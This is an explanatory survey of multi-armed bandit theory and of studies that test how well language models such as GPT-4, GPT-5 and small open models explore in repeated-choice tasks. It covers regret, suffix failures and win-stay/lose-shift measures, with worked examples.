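# Language models in repeated choice tasks: bandit tests, adversarial tests and reinforcement-learning training

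## Repeated choice with feedback: the basic ideas

A bandit task is a repeated choice among several options, called arms, whose average rewards the chooser does not know. On each trial, the chooser picks one arm and sees only that arm's reward. The name comes from casino slot machines, once nicknamed one-armed bandits. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, describes a gambler facing several machines that look identical but pay at different rates. According to *Bandits roaming Hilbert space* (2025), Thompson proposed the problem in 1933 as a model of medical trials. A doctor who gives a patient one treatment does not learn how that patient would have responded to the other.

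Since about 2023, researchers have put large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots, in the same position. The model reads a description of the options, names one, reads what it earned, and then chooses again. The researchers test whether its later choices make good use of the earlier outcomes. This matters more as people use these models as agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines agents as systems that act, observe the effects, and use the feedback to adapt their policy. A policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation.

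The experiments come from two research traditions. In psychology, experimenters give people repeated choices with payoffs and study the patterns in their behavior. Binz, Schulz, Coda-Forno and others gave similar tasks to language models, often to find out whether a model shows human-like biases. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning concerned with acting to collect reward, instead measure how far a model falls short of a good algorithm. *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) reports an early large test of this second kind.

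### Why the task is so small

A bandit task needs several arms, payoffs that vary from one try to the next, and feedback only on the arm chosen. With one arm, there would be no choice to make. If each arm always paid the same amount, one try of each would show which is best. If the chooser saw what every arm would have paid, it could learn just as much by watching. In an example from Slivkins, an investor who buys one stock still sees how all the others moved that day. A news site that shows a reader one headline, however, never finds out whether that reader would have clicked on another.

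In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, Foster and Rakhlin (2023) arrange decision problems on a spectrum and use bandits to isolate one difficulty, which is that the learner's own decisions determine what data it gets. Krishnamurthy and colleagues similarly separate three abilities that a decision-making agent needs: generalising from cases it has seen, planning for long-term consequences, and exploring. A bandit task tests exploration almost by itself, so a failure is fairly easy to interpret. Bad planning cannot explain it, though bad arithmetic over a long history can. A success is less informative, because most real tasks also require planning and generalisation.

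The basic version has $K$ arms and $T$ trials, and a run is one full sequence of trials. Arm $a$ has a mean reward $\mu(a)$ that stays the same throughout the run, and each reward is an independent draw. Problems in which rewards drift or an adversary picks them call for different algorithms. The main test in Krishnamurthy and colleagues, used as the example here, has five arms and rewards of 0 or 1. The best arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other four do so with probability 0.4. The chooser does not know these probabilities.

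Exploration means trying an arm to learn about it, and exploitation means choosing the arm that looks best so far. A chooser that only explores never uses what it learns, and one that only exploits may settle on the wrong arm without noticing.

Total reward is an awkward score, because some tasks simply pay more than others. The usual score is regret, the expected reward lost by not choosing the best arm on every trial:

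$$R(T) = \mu^{*} \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t)$$

Here $\mu^{*}$ is the mean reward of the best arm and $a_t$ is the arm chosen on trial $t$. The formula uses mean rewards rather than actual payouts, so a lucky draw from a bad arm does not reduce regret. In the five-arm task, each choice of a wrong arm adds 0.2. Someone who picks at random is wrong four times in five on average and has an expected regret of 16 after 100 trials, compared with 20 for someone who chooses a wrong arm every time. Theorists mostly care about how fast regret grows with $T$. If it keeps rising in proportion to $T$, the chooser has stopped improving. If it rises more slowly than $T$, the average regret per trial shrinks towards zero, which is the standard criterion for success.

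### How greedy choice loses the best arm

The greedy algorithm tries every arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. It has no deliberate exploration step. In the five-arm task, it permanently stops choosing the best arm in at least a third of runs.

Suppose the best arm pays nothing on its single try, which has probability 0.4, while at least one of the other four pays. All four fail with probability $0.6^4 \approx 0.13$, so at least one of them pays with probability 0.87. The draws are independent, and the probability of both events together is

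$$0.4 \times (1 - 0.6^4) \approx 0.35$$

At this point the best arm has an average of 0 and some rival has an average of 1. The rival's average will fall towards 0.4, but it can never reach 0 because the arm has already had a success. Even after one success and 99 failures it would be 0.01, which is still higher than the best arm's average. Greedy therefore never picks the best arm again, and since an arm's average changes only when greedy picks it, the best arm's average stays at 0. Each further trial adds another 0.2 of regret.

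The 0.35 is a lower bound. If all five arms fail at first and greedy breaks ties at random, a weak arm will probably succeed before the best one does, which raises the total to about 0.39. The best arm can also succeed at first and fall behind later. After one success and two failures its average is 1/3, and another arm whose average settles near its true 0.4 may then stay ahead forever. Krishnamurthy and colleagues simulated greedy 1,000 times on this task. In 48% of the 100-trial runs and 47% of the 200-trial runs, it never chose the best arm in the second half.

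Foster and Rakhlin show the same trap with two arms. One always gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and otherwise 0. With probability 1/4, the better arm gives 0 on its first try, and a greedy chooser then picks the other arm on every later trial. They attribute this to missing feedback rather than to choices being made in sequence, because a greedy chooser that saw every arm's reward on every trial would soon correct its mistake.

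A longer warm-up helps, but only up to a point. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first general results on greedy's failure. According to a later paper's summary of these results, in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026), greedy still has a substantial probability of failing even when it starts with many samples of each arm.

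The greedy algorithm can succeed if the learner knows enough about the payoffs beforehand. Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, proved that, with finitely many possible reward patterns, greedy succeeds exactly when learning the mean reward of a bad arm is enough to identify that arm as bad. In the example, a learner who knows in advance that one arm pays 0.6 and the rest pay 0.4 can rule out any arm that turns out to pay 0.4. Without that knowledge, the learner can't rule it out, because 0.4 might be the best rate available. A sentence about the payoffs in the instructions can therefore change how hard the task is.

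Greedy also does well when the task is easy. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives a case in which greedy misses the best arm with probability at least 0.01 but, with probability 0.81, loses nothing after the first tries. The same paper reports that greedy beats stronger algorithms when many arms are close to the best, because it quickly settles on one of them while the other algorithms are still exploring. A good score on such a bandit is therefore weak evidence of exploration.

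### Three algorithms that keep exploring

The simplest fix is epsilon-greedy, which makes the greedy choice with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and picks an arm at random with probability $\varepsilon$. It never stops trying any arm, but its random picks ignore what the algorithm has learned. With $\varepsilon$ fixed at 0.1, exploration alone adds 0.016 regret per trial in the five-arm task, no matter how long the task runs. The usual solution is to shrink $\varepsilon$ over time. Slivkins shows that with the right schedule, regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$.

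The upper confidence bound algorithm (UCB) directs its exploration at the arms it knows least about. It tries each arm once and then picks the arm with the highest value of

$$\mathrm{UCB}_t(a) = \bar{\mu}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n_t(a)}}$$

where $\bar{\mu}_t(a)$ is the arm's average reward so far and $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the algorithm has chosen it. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. An arm can come out on top because it has paid well or because hardly anyone has tried it, and each further try shrinks the bonus.

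The textbook bonus is very large in short runs. With $T = 100$, it is still 0.68 after 20 tries of an arm, much larger than a difference of 0.2 between arms. Krishnamurthy and colleagues used a common heuristic that replaces $2 \log T$ with 1, which reduces the bonus after 20 tries to 0.22. In the earlier example of an unlucky run, the best arm failed on its only try, so its score under this version is 0 plus a bonus of 1. A rival that averages 0.4 has a score of 0.98 after three tries, already below 1. Once the scores of the other rivals have also fallen below 1, the algorithm tries the best arm again.

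Thompson sampling, named after the author of the 1933 paper, reaches a similar result through probability. For each arm, it keeps a distribution over that arm's possible success rates. A common version starts by assuming that every rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely. On each trial, it draws one rate per arm from these distributions and picks the arm with the highest draw. The outcome then narrows that arm's distribution. Under this starting assumption, an arm that has failed once still has a 1/6 chance of drawing a higher rate than an arm that has succeeded once, whereas greedy would never choose it over that rival on the next trial.

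Both methods work on the five-arm task. In 100-trial simulations by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, UCB never chose the best arm in the second half of 2% of runs and Thompson sampling in 1%, compared with 48% for greedy. The regret of both methods grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{KT \log T}$, and Foster and Rakhlin show that no algorithm can guarantee better than order $\sqrt{KT}$ on every task. After 10,000 trials, a regret bound of order $T^{2/3}$ is about 464 and one of order $\sqrt{T}$ is 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

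These algorithms are baselines for a language model. Greedy shows how well a chooser can do without exploring, and UCB and Thompson sampling show what is achievable. The comparison is slightly unfair to the model because the algorithms keep exact counts and averages, while a language model may have to work them out from a long list of past trials.

### Tasks in which actions change what comes next

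In a bandit task, a bad choice wastes one trial but does not change the situation in the next. In most tasks people want agents to do, each action can change the situation the agent faces afterward. For example, if a program that repairs software deletes the wrong file on its third step, that file is missing on its fourth.

The standard description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a reward rule. The aim, as *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) writes it, is to maximise the expected discounted return,

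$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. A bandit task is the special case with a single state.

States add two difficulties that bandits lack. The action with the best immediate reward may lead to a state where later rewards are poor, so the chooser has to plan. And when a reward arrives only at the end of a long sequence, it is unclear which earlier actions led to it, a difficulty known as credit assignment. Chen, Lv and Xie (2026) contrast the immediate feedback of bandits with state transitions over a long horizon in *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits*.

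The theory is also less complete for problems with many steps, where Foster and Rakhlin write that it remains unclear how much deliberate exploration matters in practice, and in which domains. They regard the theory of exploration as essentially finished for problems with one decision per round, at least for worst-case questions. We can therefore say quite precisely how well a language model should do on a bandit, but much less precisely how it should explore in a long task.

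### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training has set, and on its prompt, the text in front of it. Reward can act through either. In symbols the policy is

$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t, C_t)$$

the probability of action $a_t$ given the current state $s_t$, the context $C_t$ and the weights $\theta$.

Learning in the prompt does not change $\theta$. After each trial the experimenter adds a line to the context, for instance that the model chose arm 3 and received 0, and the model reads the longer record before it chooses again. Any change in its choices must come from that record or from randomness in how the model generates text. This is in-context learning, a change in behaviour caused by the contents of the prompt. When the record consists of actions and rewards, researchers call this learning in-context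 reinforcement learning. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) treats adaptation through context, rather than through weight updates, as the defining feature. The experimenter can paste in the raw history or summarise it as a count and an average reward for each arm. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) uses the term "direct" only for the raw version.

Reinforcement learning ordinarily means learning in the weights. A training program collects the model's actions and rewards and adjusts $\theta$ so that actions that led to high reward become more probable. When the interactions have many steps, this is called agentic reinforcement learning. The adjustment takes a lot of computation, as *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out, because it requires computing how each weight affected the result. A change to the weights carries over into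 every later conversation, whereas something the model learned from its prompt, such as that arm 3 gives low rewards, is lost once the prompt is gone.

The two can also work together, since training can change how well a model learns from its prompt. Laskin and colleagues used a method called algorithm distillation, in which they trained a network on the recorded histories of a learning algorithm. The trained network reproduced the algorithm's gradual improvement without any change to its weights. According to *Reward Is Enough* (2025), the improvement appeared even on new bandits whose best arms were the opposite of those in training, so memorised answers cannot explain it. But that network was built for this purpose, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that such results leave open whether a general-purpose language model, trained in the standard way, explores when given a bandit task.

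## Setting up a bandit test and detecting a failure to explore

To run a bandit test on a language model, an experimenter has to turn the task into text. The wording can change the model's choices, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied it systematically, and several later tests borrow from their design. Their study tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, along with a compressed 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. These models are now old, so the results are not a guide to current systems.

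### Writing the prompt

The scenario is the story around the task. In one version, the model is in a room with five coloured buttons. In the other, it is a recommendation engine that shows each visitor one of five advertisements. Websites often use bandit algorithms to recommend content, so the advertising story might lead the model to draw on training text about these algorithms.

Even the names of the arms affect how well a model chooses. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three arms average rewards of 75, 50 and 25 and changed only the labels. They scaled regret so that 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. The open model Qwen3-32B scored 0.16 when the labels were random strings, but 0.79 when the worst arm was labelled "Highest" and the best arm "Lowest". The rewards in these tests had no randomness, so trying each arm once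 would have been enough to identify the best one. Qwen3-32B and another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, were also much more likely to switch arms after a negative reward than after a positive one.

The instructions can be neutral or contain a hint. In the advertising version, Krishnamurthy and colleagues' hint explained that a good strategy balances exploration and exploitation. In the button version, the hint in their printed example only tells the model that it is "a bandit algorithm". A hint makes the test easier to pass, but a pass is then weaker evidence that the model would explore without one. Austin and colleagues found that models tried more arms when the prompt told them to explore. They called this unsurprising, since the models no longer had to work out the balance themselves.

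The history can be a raw list of trials or a summary of how many times each arm was chosen and its average reward. If the reward rates are fixed, a good algorithm needs only those two numbers per arm, and the summary leaves the model with much less counting to do.

The experimenter can ask for the answer alone or allow a chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. GPT-4 often skipped the reasoning when the request for it appeared only in the opening instructions, so Krishnamurthy and colleagues added a version that repeats the request at the end of every prompt.

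The model can either name one arm or give a probability for each arm, in which case a program draws an arm from that distribution. The second format could help a model that can produce good probabilities but can't pick at random according to them. With two options for each of these five choices, there are $2^5 = 32$ prompt designs.

Each configuration pairs a prompt with a decoding temperature, which controls randomness when the model samples its next token. At temperature 0 the output is meant to be deterministic, so any exploration must come from how the model responds to the record. At temperature 1, the model may switch arms merely because the sampling is random. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did not combine temperature 1 with the distribution format, to keep the randomness of token sampling separate from the randomness of that format. That left 48 configurations.

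### Arms, gap, trials and replicates

The number of arms and the gap between the best arm and the rest determine how hard a bandit task is. The main task, described earlier, had five arms and a gap of 0.2, and an easier one had four arms and a gap of 0.5. In the buttons version of the easier task, none of the nine GPT-4 configurations that Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried abandoned the best arm, though each had only three runs. GPT-4 mostly chose greedily there, which usually works when the gap is large. They give the same explanation for why GPT-4 did well in Wu and colleagues (2024), on a bandit with two arms and a gap of 0.6.

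The remaining choices are the number of trials in a run and the number of replicates, which are repeated runs of the same configuration with fresh rewards. The main experiments used 100 trials, with 20 replicates for GPT-3.5 and 10 for the other two models. Each trial requires a separate call to the model, so a configuration with 10 replicates needs 1,000 calls. The whole study made about 200,000 calls to GPT-3.5 and 50,000 to GPT-4. To save money, the researchers tried only ten representative configurations of GPT-4 on the main task.

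Ten runs are too few to compare methods by the reward they earn. An arm that pays with probability 0.6 has a variance of $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$ per trial, and an arm that pays with probability 0.4 has the same. Over 100 trials, luck alone gives the total reward a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.24} \approx 4.9$$

Averaging over ten runs reduces this to about 1.5, and the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about 2.2. In the simulations by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, the median total was about 51 for UCB, which works, and 48 for greedy, which fails. The 3-point gap is not much larger than that standard deviation. If the true averages equal these medians, an experimenter would need about 42 runs of each method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

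In practice it would take more, because runs also differ in which arm the chooser settles on. A chooser that sticks with one arm from the start, and happens to pick the best one in half of its runs, has an expected total of 60 in those runs and 40 in the others. This raises the standard deviation of a single run's total from 4.9 to about 11. The chooser's average is 50, while Thompson sampling had a median of about 49 over 100 trials. A chooser that learns nothing can therefore match a good algorithm on reward in a short run. It falls behind only later, when Thompson sampling has found the best arm and the chooser is still on the wrong one in half of its runs.

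### Two signs of failure

Krishnamurthy and colleagues dealt with this by counting behaviour that would eventually cost reward. Their main measure is the suffix failure, a run in which the chooser never picks the best arm again after a given trial. The suffix failure frequency at trial $t$ is the share of runs in which this has happened:

$$\mathrm{SuffFailFreq}(t) = \frac{\text{runs with no choice of the best arm in trials } t,\dots,T}{\text{all runs}}$$

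Usually $t = T/2$, so a failure means the chooser never picked the best arm in the second half of the run. Like the greedy algorithm, it is unlikely to return to that arm in a longer run.

This measure would give a perfect score to someone who picks at random forever. To catch that, they also recorded how often each run chose its least-used arm. If $f_a(t)$ is the fraction of the first $t$ trials spent on arm $a$, the measure is

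$$K \cdot \mathrm{MinFrac}(t) = K \cdot \min_a f_a(t)$$

averaged over runs. It equals 1 when the chooser uses all $K$ arms equally and 0 when it never tries at least one of them. Random choice among five arms for 100 trials would score roughly 0.75, since by chance some arm always gets less than its fair share.

Here are three invented runs with arms A, B and C, where A is the best arm. Each has 12 trials, so the second half starts at trial 6 under the definition above.

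| Run | Choices | A in trials 6 to 12? | Least-used arm | $K \cdot \mathrm{MinFrac}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A B C B A B B B B B B B | No | C, 1 of 12 | 0.25 |
| 2 | A B C A B C A B C A B C | Yes | all, 4 of 12 | 1.00 |
| 3 | A B C A A B A A A A A A | Yes | C, 1 of 12 | 0.25 |

Only run 1 is a suffix failure, so the suffix failure frequency is 1/3. The average of the last column is 0.5. That column has the same value for run 1, which settled on a bad arm, and run 3, which settled on the best one. Run 2 avoided a suffix failure even though it learned nothing. A configuration therefore has to pass both checks.

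Suffix failures are much easier to detect than differences in reward. At UCB's failure rate of about 2%, five or more failures in ten runs would occur less than once in a million experiments. Ten runs without a failure are much weaker evidence, because a method that fails in a quarter of its runs would still produce that result about 6% of the time.

The near-uniform measure has no fixed cut-off. The researchers looked for a value that stayed well above those of UCB and Thompson sampling and did not fall over time.

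Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried a test that takes fewer queries than a full run, in which they showed GPT-3.5 a prepared history and recorded only its next choice. They could not tell from these single decisions whether a model was too greedy or too random, because the benchmark algorithms behaved too differently from one history to another. UCB picked the least-tried arm 46% of the time when the history came from random choices, but only 9% when it came from UCB's own choices.

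### The results for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2

The table shows Krishnamurthy and colleagues' results for the five-arm task with 100 trials. The basic prompt uses the buttons, neutral wording, a raw history and no chain of thought, and asks for one arm. The temperature is 0 unless the table gives another value. The median reward is scaled so that 0 is the expected reward for never choosing the best arm and 1 is that for always choosing it.

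| Chooser | Median reward | Suffix failures | $K \cdot \mathrm{MinFrac}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 0.47 | 1% | 0.28 |
| UCB | 0.55 | 2% | 0.18 |
| Greedy | 0.40 | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.63 | 50% | 0.03 |
| Basic, temperature 1 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.04 |
| Basic, distribution | 0.33 | 0% | 0.41 |
| Basic plus chain of thought | 0.35 | 50% | 0.09 |
| Basic plus summary | 0.60 | 60% | 0.07 |
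| Basic plus hint | 0.45 | 70% | 0.05 |
| Hint, summary, chain of thought | 0.68 | 30% | 0.09 |
| The same, temperature 1 | 0.28 | 20% | 0.19 |
| The same, distribution | 0.37 | 0% | 0.49 |
| Hint, summary, repeated request for chain of thought | 0.47 | 0% | 0.33 |

GPT-4 with the basic prompt earned more reward than both good algorithms, but in five of its ten runs it never chose the best arm in the second half. In a longer test of 20 runs with 500 trials each, more than 60% of runs ended in suffix failure, and the average reward was clearly below that of the good algorithms.

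Only the configuration in the last row passed both checks. Asking for a distribution removed the suffix failures, but GPT-4 then kept spreading its choices over all the arms, and this did not improve over time in a follow-up with 200 trials. Adding the hint, the summary or the chain of thought alone did not help. The differences between 50%, 60% and 70% in these rows amount to only one or two runs, so they are not evidence that the hint did harm.

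*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports a better result for hints. In its tests with three and five arms, GPT-4 had the lowest regret when the prompt explicitly told it to explore, while models given only a general goal often settled early on a poor arm. This result may be compatible with the earlier one, because telling a model to explore is a stronger hint than telling it that it is a bandit algorithm.

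GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did worse than GPT-4. GPT-3.5 had suffix failures in 17 of 20 runs, and Llama 2 in all 10, when the prompt combined the buttons scenario with a hint, a summary and chain of thought at temperature 0. A prompt that works well for one model may therefore work poorly for another.

The effect of a prompt change also depended on the scenario. In the advertising version with a hint, a summary and chain of thought, asking GPT-4 for a distribution had the opposite effect from the one it had in the buttons version. GPT-4 chose greedily on every trial, and two of the three runs were suffix failures.

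### Two readings of one success

Krishnamurthy and colleagues ran the successful prompt again with 200 trials and 40 replicates. GPT-4 had suffix failures in 3% of runs, and its choices looked much like those of Thompson sampling. The positive interpretation is that GPT-4 could already explore in 2023 when given the right prompt.

The negative reading is that the model seems to have needed an outside program to summarise the history for it. When the researchers replaced the summary with the raw history and kept everything else the same, suffix failures rose to 12%. A summarising program is trivial to write for five buttons, but if there are hundreds of arms, or if the best arm depends on who is visiting the website, each average is based on only one or two tries. Someone would then have to design a better way to summarise the data, which may be most of the work of solving the problem.

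The evidence that the summary reduced the failure rate is suggestive at best. In 40 runs per prompt, there was one failure with the summary (3%) and five with the raw history (12%). If both prompts had the same true failure rate, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. The raw-history prompt is clearly worse than UCB, though, because UCB's 2% failure rate would produce five or more failures in 40 runs only about once in a thousand experiments.

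Krishnamurthy and colleagues report that Park and colleagues (2024) later ran the same five-arm task and that both GPT-4 and its successor GPT-4o succeeded. The prompt in the later study asked for a chain of thought and a distribution over the arms, and it presented the history with importance weighting, which scales up the outcomes of arms that the model was unlikely to choose. Without the weighting, GPT-4o had suffix failures and GPT-4 spread its choices too evenly. So the successful prompt from the earlier study is not the only one that works, though both studies processed the history before giving it to the model.

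### Feedback in words only

A raw history still shows rewards as numbers. *TextBandit* (Lim, Damerla and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with sentences telling the model whether it had earned a token, and showed earlier outcomes as lines such as "Slot machine 1 won". In the two-arm version, the machines paid out with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.65. Four small open models played 500 runs of 25 choices each, without a chain of thought.

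Qwen3-4B chose the best arm 89.2% of the time, compared with 51.1% for Thompson sampling. Qwen3-8B chose it 37.5% of the time, Llama-3.1-8B 31.6% and Phi-2 25.4%. The researchers suggest that the larger models overthink simple tasks.

These numbers do not fit the task as described. For every model, the "best-arm rate" equals its total reward divided by 12,500, the total number of choices, so it seems to measure how often the model won, not how often it chose the best arm. The reward totals are also implausible. Always choosing the better machine would earn about 8,125 tokens, give or take about 50, but Qwen3-4B supposedly earned 11,150. Phi-2 earned 3,181, fewer than the 3,750 expected from always choosing the worse machine.

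The baselines are odd too. Random choice between two arms should find the better one half the time, but the table gives 31.8%. That is close to the average success rate of random choice across tasks with two, three, four and five arms, so the baseline figures may pool several versions of the task. Until someone resolves these discrepancies, the study is useful as a design for verbal feedback but provides little evidence about which model learns best from it.

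### Tests on newer models

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published results from the five-arm test, with its count of suffix failures, on a current frontier model. Researchers still count suffix failures, but on small models. *DORA Explorer* (2026) uses the count on Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen-2.5 7B, and *When Greedy Wins* (2025) uses it on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters that had been trained on bandits.

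Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of a stronger model in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*. They told GPT-5, GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-7B to pass each arithmetic question to one of two colleagues, who answered correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.5. Each model played 30 runs of 50 trials. In many runs, the model chose the same colleague nearly every time, and often that was the worse one. UCB mostly chose the better colleague. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two models but still often settled on one colleague early.

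The prompt in this test included each colleague's number of tries and success rate, a warning that a colleague with few tries might deserve more, and a request to reason carefully. GPT-4 succeeded in 2024 with nearly the same elements in its prompt, so that success may not carry over to a different story and a smaller gap.

However, a gap of 0.1 is very hard to detect in 50 trials. After 25 tries of each colleague, the worse one would still look better about a quarter of the time. Ending up with the worse colleague is therefore weak evidence of a failure to explore, and it loses at most 5 correct answers per run. Stronger evidence is that the models hardly tried the alternative. They did this even when both colleagues were equally good, though sticking with one then does not reduce accuracy.

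Other tests gave more favourable results for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, found that thinking led models to seek out uncertain arms more often. But each run of their two-arm task had only ten trials, too few to show whether a model had given up on an arm for good. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, tested exploration and exploitation separately and considered reasoning models most promising for exploitation.

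In tests by Austin and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small reasoning model, matched UCB's regret of 0.15 when the arms had random names. The researchers adapted their prompt from the successful 2024 prompt and ran each condition ten times. Because each arm's reward did not vary in this comparison, the result shows that the model tried the arms and remembered their rewards. It does not show that the model would return to a good arm after an unlucky start, which a greedy strategy fails to do. Meaningful names could still mislead the model, whose regret was 0.56 in a clothing-recommendation task where the descriptions pointed to the wrong item.

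GPT-5 has also fallen short on search problems that are not bandits. In *Failing to Explore*, by JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), a model queries a hidden environment a limited number of times, and its score is the best value it finds. One environment is a tree in which some branches start well and then stop improving, while others start poorly and end much higher. With 36 queries on this tree, GPT-5 reached 0.58 of the maximum, compared with 0.94 for a simple program that picks nodes at random but favours those below high-reward parents. More reasoning did not reliably help. When the task was to find the highest peak of a hidden curve, the smaller GPT-5 mini scored 0.85 without its reasoning mode and 0.61 with it.

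## Measuring how choices change after wins and losses

A suffix failure shows that a run went wrong, but not how the chooser responded to each outcome. Psychologists usually measure that response by counting how often a person changes arm after a reward and after no reward, then fitting a simple learning rule to the whole sequence of choices. Wang, Ward and Zhang applied both methods to DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 in a bandit study of March 2026. They concluded that the models learn slowly from rewards and then almost always follow their preferences. The models certainly switched arms very rarely, but it is much less certain that these two tendencies explain why.

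### Scoring a run by hand

The loss-shift rate is the share of unrewarded trials after which the chooser changes arm:

$$\text{loss-shift} = \frac{\text{changes of arm after an unrewarded trial}}{\text{unrewarded trials that have a next trial}}$$

The win-shift rate is the same fraction for rewarded trials. Many papers report win-stay instead, which is 1 minus win-shift.

Choice bias is a preference for an option regardless of its payoffs, such as favouring whichever arm the prompt lists first. Stubbornness is how strongly a chooser sticks to one arm during a run. An experimenter can score it as the share of trials spent on the most-chosen arm or the share of choices that repeat the previous one. Either score is 1 if the chooser never leaves its first arm. Rigidity is a looser term for choices that barely respond to outcomes, and researchers infer it from the other measures.

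Here is an invented run of ten trials:

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm | A | A | A | B | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Seven trials earned nothing, but no choice follows trial 10, so only six count toward the loss-shift rate. The chooser changed arm after two of them, trials 3 and 4, so the rate is 2/6, or 0.33. It stayed after all three rewarded trials, so the win-shift rate is 0. It chose A in nine of ten trials, so its stubbornness is 0.9 by the first method. The second method gives 7/9, or 0.78, because the single visit to B counts as two changes of arm, from A to B and back.

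This run isn't enough to identify a choice bias. The chooser may prefer A because A gave a reward or because A came first in the prompt, and distinguishing these explanations would require many runs with the order swapped.

A chooser can have a low loss-shift rate without neglecting any arm. Someone who plays A for 50 trials and then B for 50 switches arms once in 99 opportunities, but samples both equally.

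### What the models did with equal and unequal arms

Wang, Ward and Zhang had each model choose between two arms. In one condition, both arms gave a reward with probability 0.25. In the second, one arm gave a reward with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25. Each condition had 200 runs of 100 trials, and the researchers repeated the test under four decoding settings. The model had to answer with a single token.

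Strict decoding makes a model give its most probable answer nearly every time. With strict decoding and equal arms, stubbornness was 0.90 to 0.97 and the loss-shift rate was 0.03 to 0.09. When an arm gives a reward a quarter of the time, about 75 trials in each run go unrewarded, so the models changed arm after a loss roughly two to seven times per run. The order of the options influenced which arm a model settled on, as a slight preference for a position grew into a policy of choosing one arm.

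When the arms are equal, regret is zero whatever the model chooses, so staying with one arm after losses is not necessarily a failure to learn. But the model starts without the information that the arms are equal. If it has tried only one arm and been rewarded a quarter of the time, there is good reason to try the other. Once it has tried both often enough to show that neither is much better, staying with one is as good as any other choice. The loss-shift rate can be equally low in both situations, so equal arms are a poor test of learning, though they are a good test of choice bias.

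With unequal arms, the models earned about 73 to 74 rewards per run of 100 trials. Always choosing the better arm would earn 75 on average, and choosing at random would earn 50. Each choice of the weaker arm lowers the expected total by half a reward, so the models chose it only about two to four times per run. Wang, Ward and Zhang stress that the models fell short of an oracle, which knows the better arm from the start, and rarely rechecked the weaker one. The oracle is a harsh standard, because anyone who has to find the better arm must try the other a few times.

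Simpler strategies would score lower than the models' 73 rewards per 100 trials. The greedy algorithm would average about 69, because chance early results would leave it stuck on the weaker arm in about 11% of runs. A strategy that considers only the last outcome, always staying after a win and sometimes switching after a loss, would end up on the better arm three-quarters of the time and average about 62.5, no matter how often it switched after losses. The models must therefore have used more than the last outcome.

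A mean of 73 could come from 200 runs that each chose the weaker arm on four trials, or from 192 runs that never chose it and 8 that always did. Only the second case would be a failure to explore, and a count of suffix failures would detect it.

Because the models were limited to one token, they could not work out each arm's average in writing before they answered, so the results cover only immediate choices. Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning can change such choices, but it may not be enough by itself to improve them, since adding only a chain of thought did not help GPT-4 in the five-arm task.

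A month later, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026), the same group, tested newer models in *Comparative reversal learning reveals rigid adaptation in LLMs under non-stationary uncertainty*. The payoffs changed during the run, and the models could again answer with only one letter. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a loss-shift rate of about 0.04, while Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.2 had rates between 0.21 and 0.24. So the extreme reluctance to switch was not common to all three models, but a loss also meant something different in this task, because it could be a sign that the payoffs had changed.

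### Why decoding settings made little difference

Strict decoding could cause a low switching rate, so the March study varied the decoding temperature and top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. The same broad patterns appeared under all four combinations of these settings.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that at temperature 1 the model gives arm A a probability $q$ and arm B the rest. At temperature $\tau$ the probability of A becomes

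$$q_\tau = \frac{q^{1/\tau}}{q^{1/\tau} + (1-q)^{1/\tau}}$$

If $q$ is 0.95 at temperature 1, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of A to 0.997, and a temperature of 1.5 lowers it to 0.88. A remains the more likely choice at all three temperatures. With temperature 1 and top-p at 0.9, the model would never choose B, because A's probability alone exceeds the limit.

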